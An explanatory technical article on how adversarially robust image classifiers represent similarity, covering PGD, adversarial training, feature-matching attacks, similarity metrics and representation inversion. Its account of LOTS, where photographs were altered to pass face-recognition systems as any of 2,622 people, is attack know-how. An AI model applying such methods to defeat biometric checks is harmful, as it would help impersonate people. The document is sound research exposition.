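# How adversarially robust image models represent similarity between inputs and targets

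## What do representation, target and robustness mean here?

An adversarially robust image model is a neural network trained to classify pictures correctly even after someone makes the small pixel changes most likely to fool it. This training was first used to defend against tampering, but it also changes which pictures a network treats as alike. Every image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and treats pictures with nearly equal lists as nearly interchangeable. With an ordinary network, an experimenter can give a photograph of a dog almost the same representation as an unrelated photograph of a crab through changes too faint for anyone to notice. This is much harder with a robust network, and a dog picture changed until it matches the crab's representation usually comes to look like the crab. The question is whether two pictures with matching representations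 must share content or are only likely to.

The experimenter alters the *source image* to try to make its representation match that of the *target image*. In the literature on adversarial attacks, "target" often means a class label instead, which is a much looser goal because many different pictures share the same label.

### From pixels to a representation

Many of the experiments use ResNet-50, one of a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Forty-nine layers reduce this to a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels at each, where each channel responds to some pattern learned in training. The network then averages each channel over the 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers. The fiftieth and final layer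 uses weighted sums of these numbers to compute a score for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The network labels the image with the highest-scoring category.

The 2,048 numbers are the representation, written R(x) for an image x. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, define it as the activations of the penultimate layer, and take the distance between two images in representation space to be

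‖R(x₁) − R(x₂)‖₂

that is, subtract the two lists entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. This is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to 2,048 dimensions.

Only a linear layer follows the representation, so two pictures with the same representation get the same 1,000 scores and the same label. Two pictures can also share a label when their representations are far apart.

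A raw distance between representations means little by itself, because multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten makes every distance ten times larger without changing how the network classifies images. Engstrom and colleagues remove this ambiguity in their plots by dividing the distance by the length of the target's representation. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead accept a match only if the activations agree far better than those of randomly paired training examples and the network gives both images the same label.

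Both robust and standard ResNets must give some pairs of different images exactly the same representation. A ResNet is a continuous function from 150,528 dimensions to 2,048, and no such function can give every input a different output. The existence of these pairs is therefore not evidence of a flaw in a network, though what the paired images look like can be.

### Small changes, and how small they are

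Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the picture. Such altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed them to the networks' largely linear behaviour. In a linear function, tiny changes to 150,528 input values add up to a large change in a score when they all push it in the same direction.

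Researchers define a "small" change using a norm, a single number that measures the size of the whole change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A perturbation is norm-bounded if its norm may not exceed a fixed limit, epsilon (ε).

Engstrom and colleagues train with an L2 budget of 3 on images whose values run from 0 to 1. L2 distances are easier to picture as a root-mean-square change per value, which is the distance divided by about 388, the square root of the number of values in an image (150,528). The distances for a typical pair of photographs and for the furthest possible pair come from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023).

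| L2 distance | Root-mean-square change per value | In grey levels out of 255 | What lies that far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0077 | 2 | an image and its altered copy, at a common training budget |
| 30 | 0.077 | 20 | an image and a copy with visible noise |
| 116 | 0.30 | 77 | two images whose values differ by 0.3 on this measure |
| about 130 | 0.34 | 85 | a typical pair of ImageNet photographs |
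| about 388 | 1 | 255 | an all-black and an all-white image |

A budget of 3 thus covers a little over 2% of the way from one photograph to a typical other one.

The two norms allow different changes. An L2 budget of 3 is enough to turn three pixels from black to white if all the others stay the same. This is impossible under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the usual one for ImageNet, because no value can change by more than four grey levels. But every value can change by that much at once, which gives an L2 distance of about 6.

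Neither norm measures how much a change alters what a person sees. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes with an L2 norm of up to 30 don't affect how people name objects. But when the researchers used a robust network to compute changes of norm 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category.

### Finding the worst change

The standard way to find a damaging change within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong, and works on the pixels while the network's weights stay fixed:

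1. Begin with the original image, or with a random change δ inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for how fast the loss rises as each value rises.
3. Take a step. For an L2 budget, scale the gradient to length 1, multiply it by a step size and add it to δ. For an L-infinity budget, keep only the sign of each entry, so that every value moves by the same amount.
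4. If δ now exceeds the budget, project it back. For L2 this means shrinking the whole change by the factor ε/‖δ‖₂; for L-infinity it means cutting each entry off at ε.
5. Return to step 2 with the altered image, for a fixed number of rounds.

Strictly, this kind of attack is gradient ascent, because it increases the loss on the true label. The same loop can push the image towards a chosen label by decreasing the loss on that label instead. If it decreases the distance between the image's representation and a target's, the procedure is called feature matching.

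PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images of digits and small objects. The peaks were far apart, but their heights were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that attacks relying on gradients alone would not do much better. The results are good evidence for this, though the search could still have missed an isolated higher peak.

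### Adversarial training

Ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss on labelled images (x, y) as low as possible. Mądry and colleagues put an opponent inside the average. With an L2 budget the objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data and L the loss. The inner maximum is the worst change to each image, and the outer minimum is the search for weights that do well even so. In practice the trainer runs PGD on every batch of images and then updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. Engstrom and colleagues use seven PGD steps of size 0.5, just enough to travel from the centre of the budget to its edge and a little beyond.

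A network trained this way is called a *robust model*, and one trained without it a *standard model*, but the label "robust" covers a wide range of performance. On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues correctly classifies 76.1% of untouched images and 0.1% of images attacked at a budget of 3. Their robust ResNet-50 correctly classifies 57.9% and 35.2%, so it still fails on nearly two thirds of images attacked at the budget used in its training. Restricted ImageNet is an easier version of the task, with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and crab. There, the robust network correctly classifies 92.4% of untouched images and 81.9% of attacked ones. Much of the evidence on representations comes from this easier task.

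Later models do better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with standard models of the same architectures. The robust models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unmodified images, 8.5 percentage points below their standard counterparts, and 46.7% under a standard battery of four attacks at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Because a robust network is usually less accurate on unmodified images than the standard network it is compared with, differences between their representations may not come from robustness alone.

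### Two implications that are easy to confuse

Adversarial training rewards a network for giving similar outputs to inputs x and x′ that differ by no more than ε. To infer from matching representations that two images have similar content, we need a different property. If R(x) and R(x′) nearly coincide, a person should find much the same things in x and x′, however far apart their pixels are.

Even when a model's representations are stable, two pictures with matching representations may have different content. A function that turns every picture into the same list of numbers is perfectly stable, but under it all pictures match, whatever they show. Requiring accuracy rules out that function, but not a network whose representation records only the correct class. Such a network would be both accurate and stable, yet every photograph of a dog would match every other, whatever the breed, pose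 or background.

A robust model can keep its label stable while its representation changes. The last layer of a ResNet-50 turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000 scores, so the representation can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. The training objective has no term that penalizes movement in those directions.

A classifier can be robust and still categorize images very differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, and for each one, two of the classifiers confidently chose different categories. Sixty people then chose between those two categories. On the pictures made to produce disagreement between it and another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6%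 and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

The two classifiers disagree on every picture, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person, and the four have to average 50%. The figure near 50% is therefore weak evidence against them, though it does show that none of the four consistently matched people better than the others. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer test. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This result leaves open the question about matched representations, because it concerns only labels, and two pictures with the same label may have quite different representations.

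### Judging whether two pictures share content

Testing the second implication requires a measure of semantic similarity, meaning how alike people judge the content of two images to be. The simplest method is visual inspection. Engstrom and colleagues print randomly chosen source images, targets and results side by side and describe what they see. Readers can check the descriptions against the images, which may be enough when the contrast is stark. But inspection doesn't produce a number, the judges know what they hope to find, and looking through thousands of pairs for dozens of networks is impractical.

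Asking people to name what a picture shows gives a measurable accuracy. Gaziv and colleagues showed each picture for a fifth of a second and had people pick one of nine categories, where guessing scores about 11%. Feather and colleagues used sixteen categories. They had good reason not to simply ask whether two pictures look the same, because people can spot any difference, including those irrelevant to the recognition task. Models that do capture how people recognise objects would therefore fail that test. But naming is a coarse measure. If a matched picture shows a terrier and the target shows a greyhound, both count as "dog" and the naming test records a success. Naming also works only for pictures that contain something with a name.

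In a two-way forced choice, people see the altered picture and decide which of two others it resembles more. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues used the target and the source as the two options. This test can detect similarity within a category and needs no labels, but it measures only relative similarity. The sources were random noise, and a smudge with roughly the right colours may well look more like a photograph than like noise. The researchers therefore added a matching task with three candidate targets, and a harder version in which the three resemble one another. People can also choose which kind of similarity to judge by, a weakness of forced choice that *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) discusses.

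The same work introduced LPIPS, a computed substitute for human judges. It feeds both images through an existing classifier and compares their activations at several layers:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − bₗₚ) ‖₂²

Here aₗₚ and bₗₚ are the two images' activations at layer l and position p, each scaled to length 1. Nₗ is the number of positions, wₗ contains the weight for each channel, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human choices about which of two distorted patches was closer to an original, using a collection of 484,000 judgements. Before any fitting, the networks' features matched human choices 67 to 69% of the time, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance and 73.9% for agreement between people.

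The patches were only 64 pixels wide, to keep the judgements on low-level similarity. LPIPS's training therefore covered blur, noise and colour shifts, but not whether two separate photographs show the same kind of thing. Nanda and colleagues gave LPIPS and people the same forced choice. For a robust ImageNet ResNet-50, people selected the target 99.5% of the time and LPIPS 53.6%, though the LPIPS figure varied by about 20 points depending on the network it used. For the standard ResNet-50, people selected the target 5.3% of the time and LPIPS 0.4%. LPIPS separated robust from standard networks as people did, which supports their conclusion that it ranks models much as people do. But among their three robust ImageNet models, people ranked the ResNet-50 first and LPIPS ranked VGG16 first. An LPIPS score is safer as a sign of a large difference than as a measure of how alike two pictures look.

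DreamSim, a newer measure, is designed to capture higher-level similarity. According to *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025), it agrees well with human judgement but penalises flaws in prominent objects more than flaws in the background, so it may rate two images as similar when they show the same animal in different places. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, which no single score can settle. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) addresses this problem with a million human judgements on 25,000 image triplets and a measure that takes a written prompt naming the aspect to compare.

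## How is an image altered to take on another image's representation?

Feature matching is an optimisation problem over the pixels of the source image. If xₛ is the source, xₜ the target and ε the budget in the L-infinity norm, the task is to find

min over x of ‖R(x) − R(xₜ)‖₂², subject to ‖x − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε

The procedure is the PGD loop with a different loss:

1. Choose a source, a target and a layer. Run the target through the network once and store R(xₜ).
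2. Run the current image x through the network (at the start, x is the source) and compute the gap R(x) − R(xₜ).
3. Compute the gradient of half the squared gap with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule this is J(x)ᵀ(R(x) − R(xₜ)). J(x), the Jacobian, is a table with a row for each of the 2,048 features and a column for each of the 150,528 pixel values. Each entry is the rate at which one feature rises as one pixel value rises.
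4. Subtract a small multiple of the gradient from x.
5. Project x back into the budget, and keep every value between black and white.
6. Return to step 2 until the distance passes a threshold, stops falling or the steps run out.

A pixel therefore changes most when changing it moves many features towards the target image's values at once. A feature that already matches its target value adds nothing to the gradient.

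If there is no limit on how much the source image may change, the target image itself is a perfect solution. Gradient descent rarely reaches it, because it starts from the source image and usually finds another match first. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, rely on this. They start from a random image of a different class, so that gradient descent adds the features the network uses but not those that merely accompany them in photographs. The objective contains no term for how the result looks.

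Making a ResNet-50 choose a given category is a much easier goal than matching another image's representation exactly. The attacker only has to raise that category's score above the other 999, which puts 999 inequalities on the representation, whereas an exact match has to satisfy 2,048 equations.

### The first matches between photographs

The idea predates its use on deep networks. By 2011, Tatu and colleagues could make any two images nearly identical under SIFT, a hand-designed image descriptor, by adding suitable noise. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), Mahendran and Vedaldi used gradient descent to match representations in a deep network. They wanted to see what information a representation retains, so they started from random noise and added a penalty that favoured smooth images.

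Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from a photograph instead and strictly limited how far it could change. Most of their experiments use Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier whose penultimate layer, FC7, outputs 4,096 numbers. They usually let each pixel value change by up to 10 grey levels out of 255. If every value changed by that much, the L2 distance would be about 15, five times the common training budget of 3. They reported that the target was never visible in the altered picture, but they judged this by eye and didn't test it on other people.

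Progress was measured as the altered image's distance from the target divided by the source image's distance from the target. A ratio of 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match.

| Layer of Caffenet | Numbers in the layer | Budget of 5 grey levels | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 (early) | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Norm2 (early) | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
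| FC7 (penultimate) | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| FC7, untrained network with orthonormal random weights | 4,096 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

At the penultimate layer, a change of 10 grey levels closed 88% of the distance to the target on average. To judge whether the remaining 12% was small, Sabour and colleagues compared it with the distances between ordinary photographs. The altered image was often the target's nearest neighbour, and much closer to it than photographs of the target's class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. In 71 of 100 pairs, the altered image and the target had the same three nearest neighbours, and in 95 they shared at least two. For the five other networks tested, the corresponding figures were 72 to 91 and 97 to 100. The altered images had also moved far from their sources, and only 8% were closer to their source than two photographs of the source's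 class typically are to each other.

In the same experiments, feature matching changed activity inside the network more than label attacks did. Of the FC7 units active for either the source or the altered image, 12% were active for both after feature matching, compared with 39% after a label attack. Feature-matched images also lay among the target's neighbours, as ordinary photographs do, while label-attack images tended to lie away from their nearest neighbours.

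The main distance measurements cover more than 20,000 pairs but only 20 source images, so they are better evidence that the choice of target hardly matters than that the choice of source hardly matters. Most surprisingly, the method brings the untrained network's representations as close together as the trained network's. With ordinary random weights, the ratio at 10 grey levels is 0.26, still a large reduction. Standard training therefore can't be the only cause of these matches, and Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's architecture is partly responsible.

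### LOTS: any layer, any target

Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from earlier gradients and takes a lot of computation to run on many images. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, replaced it with plain gradient steps. Their method, layerwise origin-target synthesis, divides each gradient by its largest entry, so the pixel value that changes most moves by exactly one grey level. It rounds the image to whole grey levels before testing for a match, but carries the unrounded values into the next step so small changes can accumulate.

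LOTS, the method of Rozsa and colleagues, alters an image until its representation is within a chosen distance of the target's, with no limit on how much the pixels can change. Sabour and colleagues instead set such a limit and make the distance as small as they can within it. Because LOTS stops as soon as it reaches the chosen distance, the change is usually faint, but it isn't guaranteed to be the smallest that would work.

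The target can also be any list of numbers, even one that no actual image produces. This suits attacks on face recognition systems, which often store the average representation of several photographs of a person and accept a new photograph if its representation is close enough. Rozsa and colleagues altered photographs of 12 people, trying to make each one pass for every person in a collection of 2,622. Against systems that compare representations by distance, every attempt succeeded within 500 steps. Against the full classifier built on the same network, about 98% succeeded, and the 41 to 45 failures for each photograph involved mostly the same targets.

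They conclude that systems comparing representations are easier to attack than the classifier. But their successful attacks match the target's representation less closely than those of Sabour and colleagues. They set the acceptance threshold so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people would pass by chance. At that rate, an unaltered photograph of a stranger would pass for two or three of the 2,622 people on average. An altered image fools the system if the distance between its representation and the target's is below the threshold, even if the two representations are not nearly identical.

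On average, 54% of the images Sabour and colleagues made with one network also fooled other networks, though usually not into choosing the target's class. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) designed a version of feature matching specifically to attack networks they had no access to.

### Why matches must exist, and why they need not be close

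Many images must share a representation in a ResNet-50. With 256 levels for each of the 150,528 values in an input image, there are 2^1,204,224 possible images. If the computer stores each of the 2,048 features in 32 bits, there are at most 2^65,536 possible representations. Each representation that occurs is therefore shared by an average of at least 2^1,138,688 images, nearly all of which look like noise.

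A similar count applies very close to a single image. The Jacobian has 2,048 rows, so very small steps in at least 148,480 of the 150,528 independent directions in pixel space (98.6%) leave the representation unchanged. But these steps only produce other images with the *source's* representation. To reach the target's, the image has to move in the remaining directions, and the count doesn't determine how far.

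Two toy representations show the difference. Each reduces an image to a single number, discarding 150,527 dimensions. The first is the average of all the pixel values. If the source averages 0.2 and the target 0.7, every match must raise the values by 0.5 on average, which takes an L2 change of at least 194, so no faint match exists for an optimiser to find. The second is the average after flipping the sign of every second value, as on a chessboard. It is close to zero for most pictures because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. If two photographs differ by 0.005 on this measure, changing every value of the source by 0.005, or about one grey level, produces an exact match at an L2 distance of 1.9.

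The distance to a match depends on how fast the representation can change. If an L2 change of size 1 in the pixels can move the representation by at most K, then every exact match satisfies

‖x − xₛ‖₂ ≥ ‖R(xₛ) − R(xₜ)‖₂ / K

Training can change K, or the distances between the representations of ordinary photographs, while the number of features stays at 2,048. This is how two networks with the same architecture can differ so much in how easily an image can be made to match a target.

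The measurements on Caffenet also show that a layer's dimension alone is a poor predictor of how closely an altered image can match the target's representation. Norm2 has less than a quarter as many numbers as Conv2, but their ratios are almost identical. The counting argument doesn't apply to Conv2, because that layer has more numbers than the network's input image, which has 154,587. Changing each pixel by at most 10 grey levels still closed a third of the distance at that layer.

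A linear approximation around the source also fails to reproduce most of the effect. Sabour and colleagues computed alterations using the network's best linear approximation at the source, R(xₛ) + J(xₛ)(x − xₛ), instead of the network itself. The resulting images stayed at 80% or more of the original distance from the target. The successful matches depend on how the Jacobian J changes as the image changes, which is why the algorithm recomputes the gradient at every step.

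### When is a match good enough?

Engstrom and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues divide the remaining distance by the length of the target's representation. This can overstate how closely the two representations match when all representations have a large part in common. If two unrelated photographs have representations of length 100 that are only 10 apart, their relative distance is 0.1 before either is altered. Some papers also square the ratio, as Mahendran and Vedaldi do in a longer version of their work, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), so a score of 0.01 on their scale is 0.1 unsquared.

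Dividing by the average distance between random pairs of photographs avoids the problem, because two unrelated images then score about 1 no matter how much their representations have in common. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this measure in 2014 and got an average error of 8.5% at their network's last layer. Sabour and colleagues' ratio has a similar advantage, but it divides by the distance between one particular source and target, so a good match can score poorly if the source started close to the target.

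Neighbour rankings can measure how well an altered image matches its target without a unit of distance. One can count how many ordinary photographs lie closer to the target than the altered image does, or check whether the altered image and the target have the same nearest neighbours. The result depends on the collection of photographs. If few of them are similar to the target, the altered image may be the target's nearest neighbour even when the match is mediocre. A distance and a rank together are more informative than either alone, while checking whether the altered image and the target get the same label is a much weaker test.

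These scores all measure agreement inside the network, not what the image looks like. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened their penalty for unnatural images, the resulting images still matched the target representations very accurately but barely resembled natural pictures.

### A weak optimiser can look like a resistant network

Finding a match within the budget proves that one exists, but a failed search may have missed one. The distance the optimiser reaches is only an upper limit on the smallest possible distance, so a poor optimiser makes any network look harder to match than it is.

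The optimiser can fail simply because some gradients are zero. Many layers set negative values to zero, so when a feature's input is well below zero, small pixel changes don't affect the feature. Its gradient is then zero, even if matching the target requires it to be large. Rozsa and colleagues avoid this problem at layer FC7 by reading its values before the negative ones are set to zero. The optimiser can also fail because it takes too few steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence whose designers had attacked it with ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, which is just enough to reach the edge of the budget in a straight line and leaves no steps for changing direction. The paper also notes that trying several random starting points can raise an attack's success rate by 10% or more.

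This mistake was once common in research on defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared robust because they made the gradients useless to an attacker. With better attacks, Athalye and his colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They list several warning signs of the problem, such as a single large step working better than many small ones, random search finding adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or a larger perturbation budget failing to make attacks more successful.

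The same signs apply to feature matching. If the change to the image is unlimited, the distance between the two representations should fall almost to zero, because the target itself is a solution. Raising the limit should never increase the distance, and once the search has converged, more steps and restarts should barely reduce it. *MemLoss* (2025) runs this last check with label attacks on a robust model and finds that extra steps and restarts lower the model's accuracy only slightly.

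According to Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, an early form of adversarial training failed such tests because it depended on misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues found no such problem in the version by Mądry and colleagues, the basis for most robust models in this field. But their evidence comes from attacks on labels. The distance to a target's representation needs its own checks because it is a different loss with different gradients.

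It is not always clear why an optimiser fails to match a target's representation. When Sabour and colleagues used a Caffenet that had been retrained to recognise photographic styles, they could easily match the final scores, but at FC7 the optimiser often stopped far from the target. They suspect that retraining had distorted the representation so that distances at FC7 were no longer a useful guide. The optimiser may also have got stuck, and they report no runs with other optimisers or more restarts that could distinguish the two explanations. There is better evidence that the optimiser works on the robust networks of Engstrom and colleagues, because the same method that fails at smaller perturbation budgets gets close to the target once the budget far exceeds the one used in training.

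## What happens when the target is matched in a robust network?

Engstrom and colleagues ran feature matching on a standard and a robust ResNet-50, with effectively no limit on pixel changes. On the standard network, the altered image matched the target's representation but often still looked like the source, whereas on the robust network it came to look like the target. Several later studies use the same method, some with less clear-cut results.

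### The same search on two networks

The main experiments use Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories into nine broad classes, such as "dog" (118 categories) and "frog" (three). The standard network correctly classifies 98.0% of untouched images and 4.7% of images attacked with an L2 budget of 3. The robust network's accuracy on untouched images is less than six points lower, compared with 18 points lower on full ImageNet. The smaller gap makes it less likely that differences between the two networks' representations come from a difference in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on full ImageNet and got nearly identical results.

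The search takes 10,000 steps of size 1, with an L2 budget of 1,000. An all-black and an all-white image are about 388 apart, so the budget does not exclude any image. A typical pair of photographs is about 130 apart, so the number of steps is also generous. No term in the objective favours natural-looking images, so whatever appears in the result comes from the network, the source and the optimiser.

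To match a target, the search has to switch off the source's features and switch on the target's. In a standard network, faint patterns can do both, so a dog can stay visible in the picture while its features vanish from the representation. In the robust network, the dog mostly has to disappear from the picture too. The results resemble the target in their high-level features without copying it exactly, and this holds when the search starts from different source images. If the robust representation constrained little of the picture, different sources should lead to visibly different results, each retaining something of its source.

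### Limiting the change

Engstrom and colleagues then repeated the search with L2 budgets from about 2 to 512. For each budget, they plotted the smallest distance to the target's representation that PGD reached, divided by the length of that representation. An image whose features were all zero would score 1. For the standard network, this relative distance gets close to 0 while the image is still near the source. For the robust network, it stays high until the budget is many times the training budget of 3.

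They also print the robust network's results at four budgets, which are easier to picture on the scale of ordinary photographs:

| L2 budget | Multiple of the training budget | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels out of 255 | Share of the distance between two typical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 2.7 | 5 | 6% |
| 32 | 11 | 21 | 25% |
| 128 | 43 | 84 | 98% |

The curve falls late because the robust representation changes slowly as the pixels change. If a change of size 3 can close at most 5% of the gap between source and target, however far the image has already moved, then closing the whole gap takes a change of at least 60. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee such a rate, because it covers only the region within 3 of each training image and penalises changes in the loss there, not changes in the representation. Most of the images along the way to a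 match lie far outside that region. The late fall therefore shows how the network behaves beyond the region covered by training, and Engstrom and colleagues cite it as evidence of more than local stability.

The bounded experiment rules out faint matches, at least those that PGD can find. It is much weaker evidence about matches in general, because a large L2 change need not bring an image closer to the target's content. If two typical photographs are 130 apart, each is roughly 92 from the average of all photographs (130 divided by the square root of 2). A budget of 128 is therefore enough to erase the source and draw something else in its place, whether or not the result looks like the target. The evidence that it does look like the target comes from the printed images rather than the curve.

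Those images often show features of the target even at small budgets, when the robust network's representation has moved only part of the way towards it. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the search reaching a match. The features can be visible even when the root-mean-square change is small, because the search can concentrate the change in a few pixel values. For example, a change of size 8 confined to 1,000 of the 150,528 pixel values alters each of them by about 65 grey levels, which is easy to see.

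### Noise as the source, and targets from outside the training classes

If the source is a photograph, some of its structure might carry over to the result, such as a plausible background or an animal-shaped outline, so Engstrom and colleagues also started from Gaussian noise. The robust network still produced recognisable versions of the target, while the standard network's results were not visually meaningful. Noise has no edges, colours or shapes, so those in the robust results can't have come from the source.

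They also used targets outside the nine classes. Some were photographs from ImageNet categories that Restricted ImageNet leaves out, and others were structured random patterns. Starting from noise, the search again produced images resembling these targets.

If the robust representation recorded only an image's class, the search would be unlikely to recover the particular shapes of a picture from outside the nine classes. The results show that the 2,048 numbers retain much more than training on nine labels required. A recovered image can still look right but have the wrong number of legs or a different background. The experiments didn't count such errors, so they don't show how much information is missing.

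### Blending two representations

If each photograph's representation can be turned back into a picture, the points between two representations might correspond to pictures as well. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues take two images x₁ and x₂, mix their representations in the proportion λ, and search for an image that matches the mixture:

x_λ = argmin over x of ‖ λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂) − R(x) ‖₂

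Setting λ to 0, 1/T, 2/T and so on up to 1 gives a sequence of T + 1 images that leads from x₂ to x₁. Averaging the pixels of two photographs produces ghosting, in which both are visible at once as if half transparent. The robust network's sequences have no ghosting, and each image looks plausible. The standard network's in-between images look much like the pixel averages where the search began.

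Interpolation with a robust network works between any two images. Earlier interpolations with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce photograph-like images from random numbers, worked only between images the generator could make. But interpolation is weak evidence on whether images with matching representations must look alike. No photograph has the mixed representation, so there is no target to compare the result with, and we can only judge whether it looks plausible. Interpolation does suggest that the robust representation is orderly between photographs as well as at them.

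### One feature at a time

A match sets all 2,048 features at once. Engstrom and colleagues also looked at what each does alone, by changing an image to make a single feature as large as possible:

maximise R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ over δ

The search for an image that strongly activates a chosen feature takes 200 steps of size 1, starting from a photograph or noise. In the robust network, a given feature produces the same kind of pattern from any starting image. One is labeled "long fish" and another "insect legs", and the test photographs that most activate these features contain the same patterns. In the standard ResNet-50, the feature's activation increases just as easily, but the image tends to look meaningless or stay close to the starting image. Standard VGG16 networks, which have a reputation for clearer features, also did worse than the robust network, even when random shifts and rotations were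 added during the search to improve the images.

Stopping the search early is a way to edit photographs. If the search ends as soon as the chosen feature is larger than all the others, the original scene remains with the feature added, such as stripes or red limbs.

These results suggest why images that match all of a target's features resemble the target. If gradient descent usually raises the "insect legs" feature by drawing insect legs, then raising every feature to the target's level will draw most of what the target contains. This explanation covers only the images that gradient descent produces, and some other image might activate the same feature without containing legs.

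### How far "seems to entail" can be taken

Engstrom and colleagues introduce the bounded experiment by saying that representation proximity "seems to entail semantic similarity" and that semantic similarity "may in fact be necessary" for a match. In their list of contributions, they state without hedging that images with similar robust representations are semantically similar.

Entailment is a claim about every image whose representation matches the target's, so a single match that looks nothing like the target would refute it. The experiments search for matches by starting from a photograph or noise and following the gradient of the representation distance. The search has no term that rewards looking different from the target, so if the gradient happens to produce recognisable shapes, it will miss any counterexamples that exist. Repeatedly finding resemblance this way supports the claim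 that matches reached by gradient descent usually resemble their targets, but it is much weaker evidence that all matches do. The counting argument doesn't settle the question either, because it gives only an average and doesn't show whether noise-like images share the representation of a given photograph.

The judgement of similarity also rests on visual inspection alone. The contrast with the standard network is large enough that bias is unlikely to explain it, but inspection is less reliable for judging how much content the pairs share.

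The range of networks is also narrow. All the robust models are ResNet-50s trained with an L2 budget of 3, and one of the two training datasets is a subset of the other. These models alone can't show whether the result depends on the architecture, the norm or the budget.

### What a trained decoder adds

One can train a second network, called a decoder, to turn representations into pictures in a single pass instead of searching for each image separately. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) trained decoders for standard and robust versions of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The decoders take the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels at 6 by 6 positions, or 9,216 numbers. Unlike a ResNet's penultimate layer, this layer keeps a coarse map of where things are in the picture.

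If F is the classifier up to that layer, f = F(x) the features of a photograph x, and G the decoder, training minimises the average of

λ₁ ‖x − G(f)‖₁ + λ₂ ‖f − F(G(f))‖₂² − λ₃ log D(G(f))

The first term compares pixels and the second compares features. D is another network, trained to distinguish photographs from reconstructions. It outputs the probability that an image is a photograph, so the third term rewards reconstructions that look real. The decoder has the same simple design for both classifiers, so a better decoder is unlikely to explain any difference between them.

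Three scores compare the reconstruction with the original photograph. PSNR measures pixel error in decibels, and an extra 2 dB means about 37% less squared error. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. A lower LPIPS score means the images are more similar.

| Terms used in training | PSNR, standard | PSNR, robust | SSIM, standard | SSIM, robust | LPIPS, standard | LPIPS, robust |
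|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 17.6 | 19.9 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Pixels and features | 14.5 | 17.2 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| All three | 15.1 | 17.2 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

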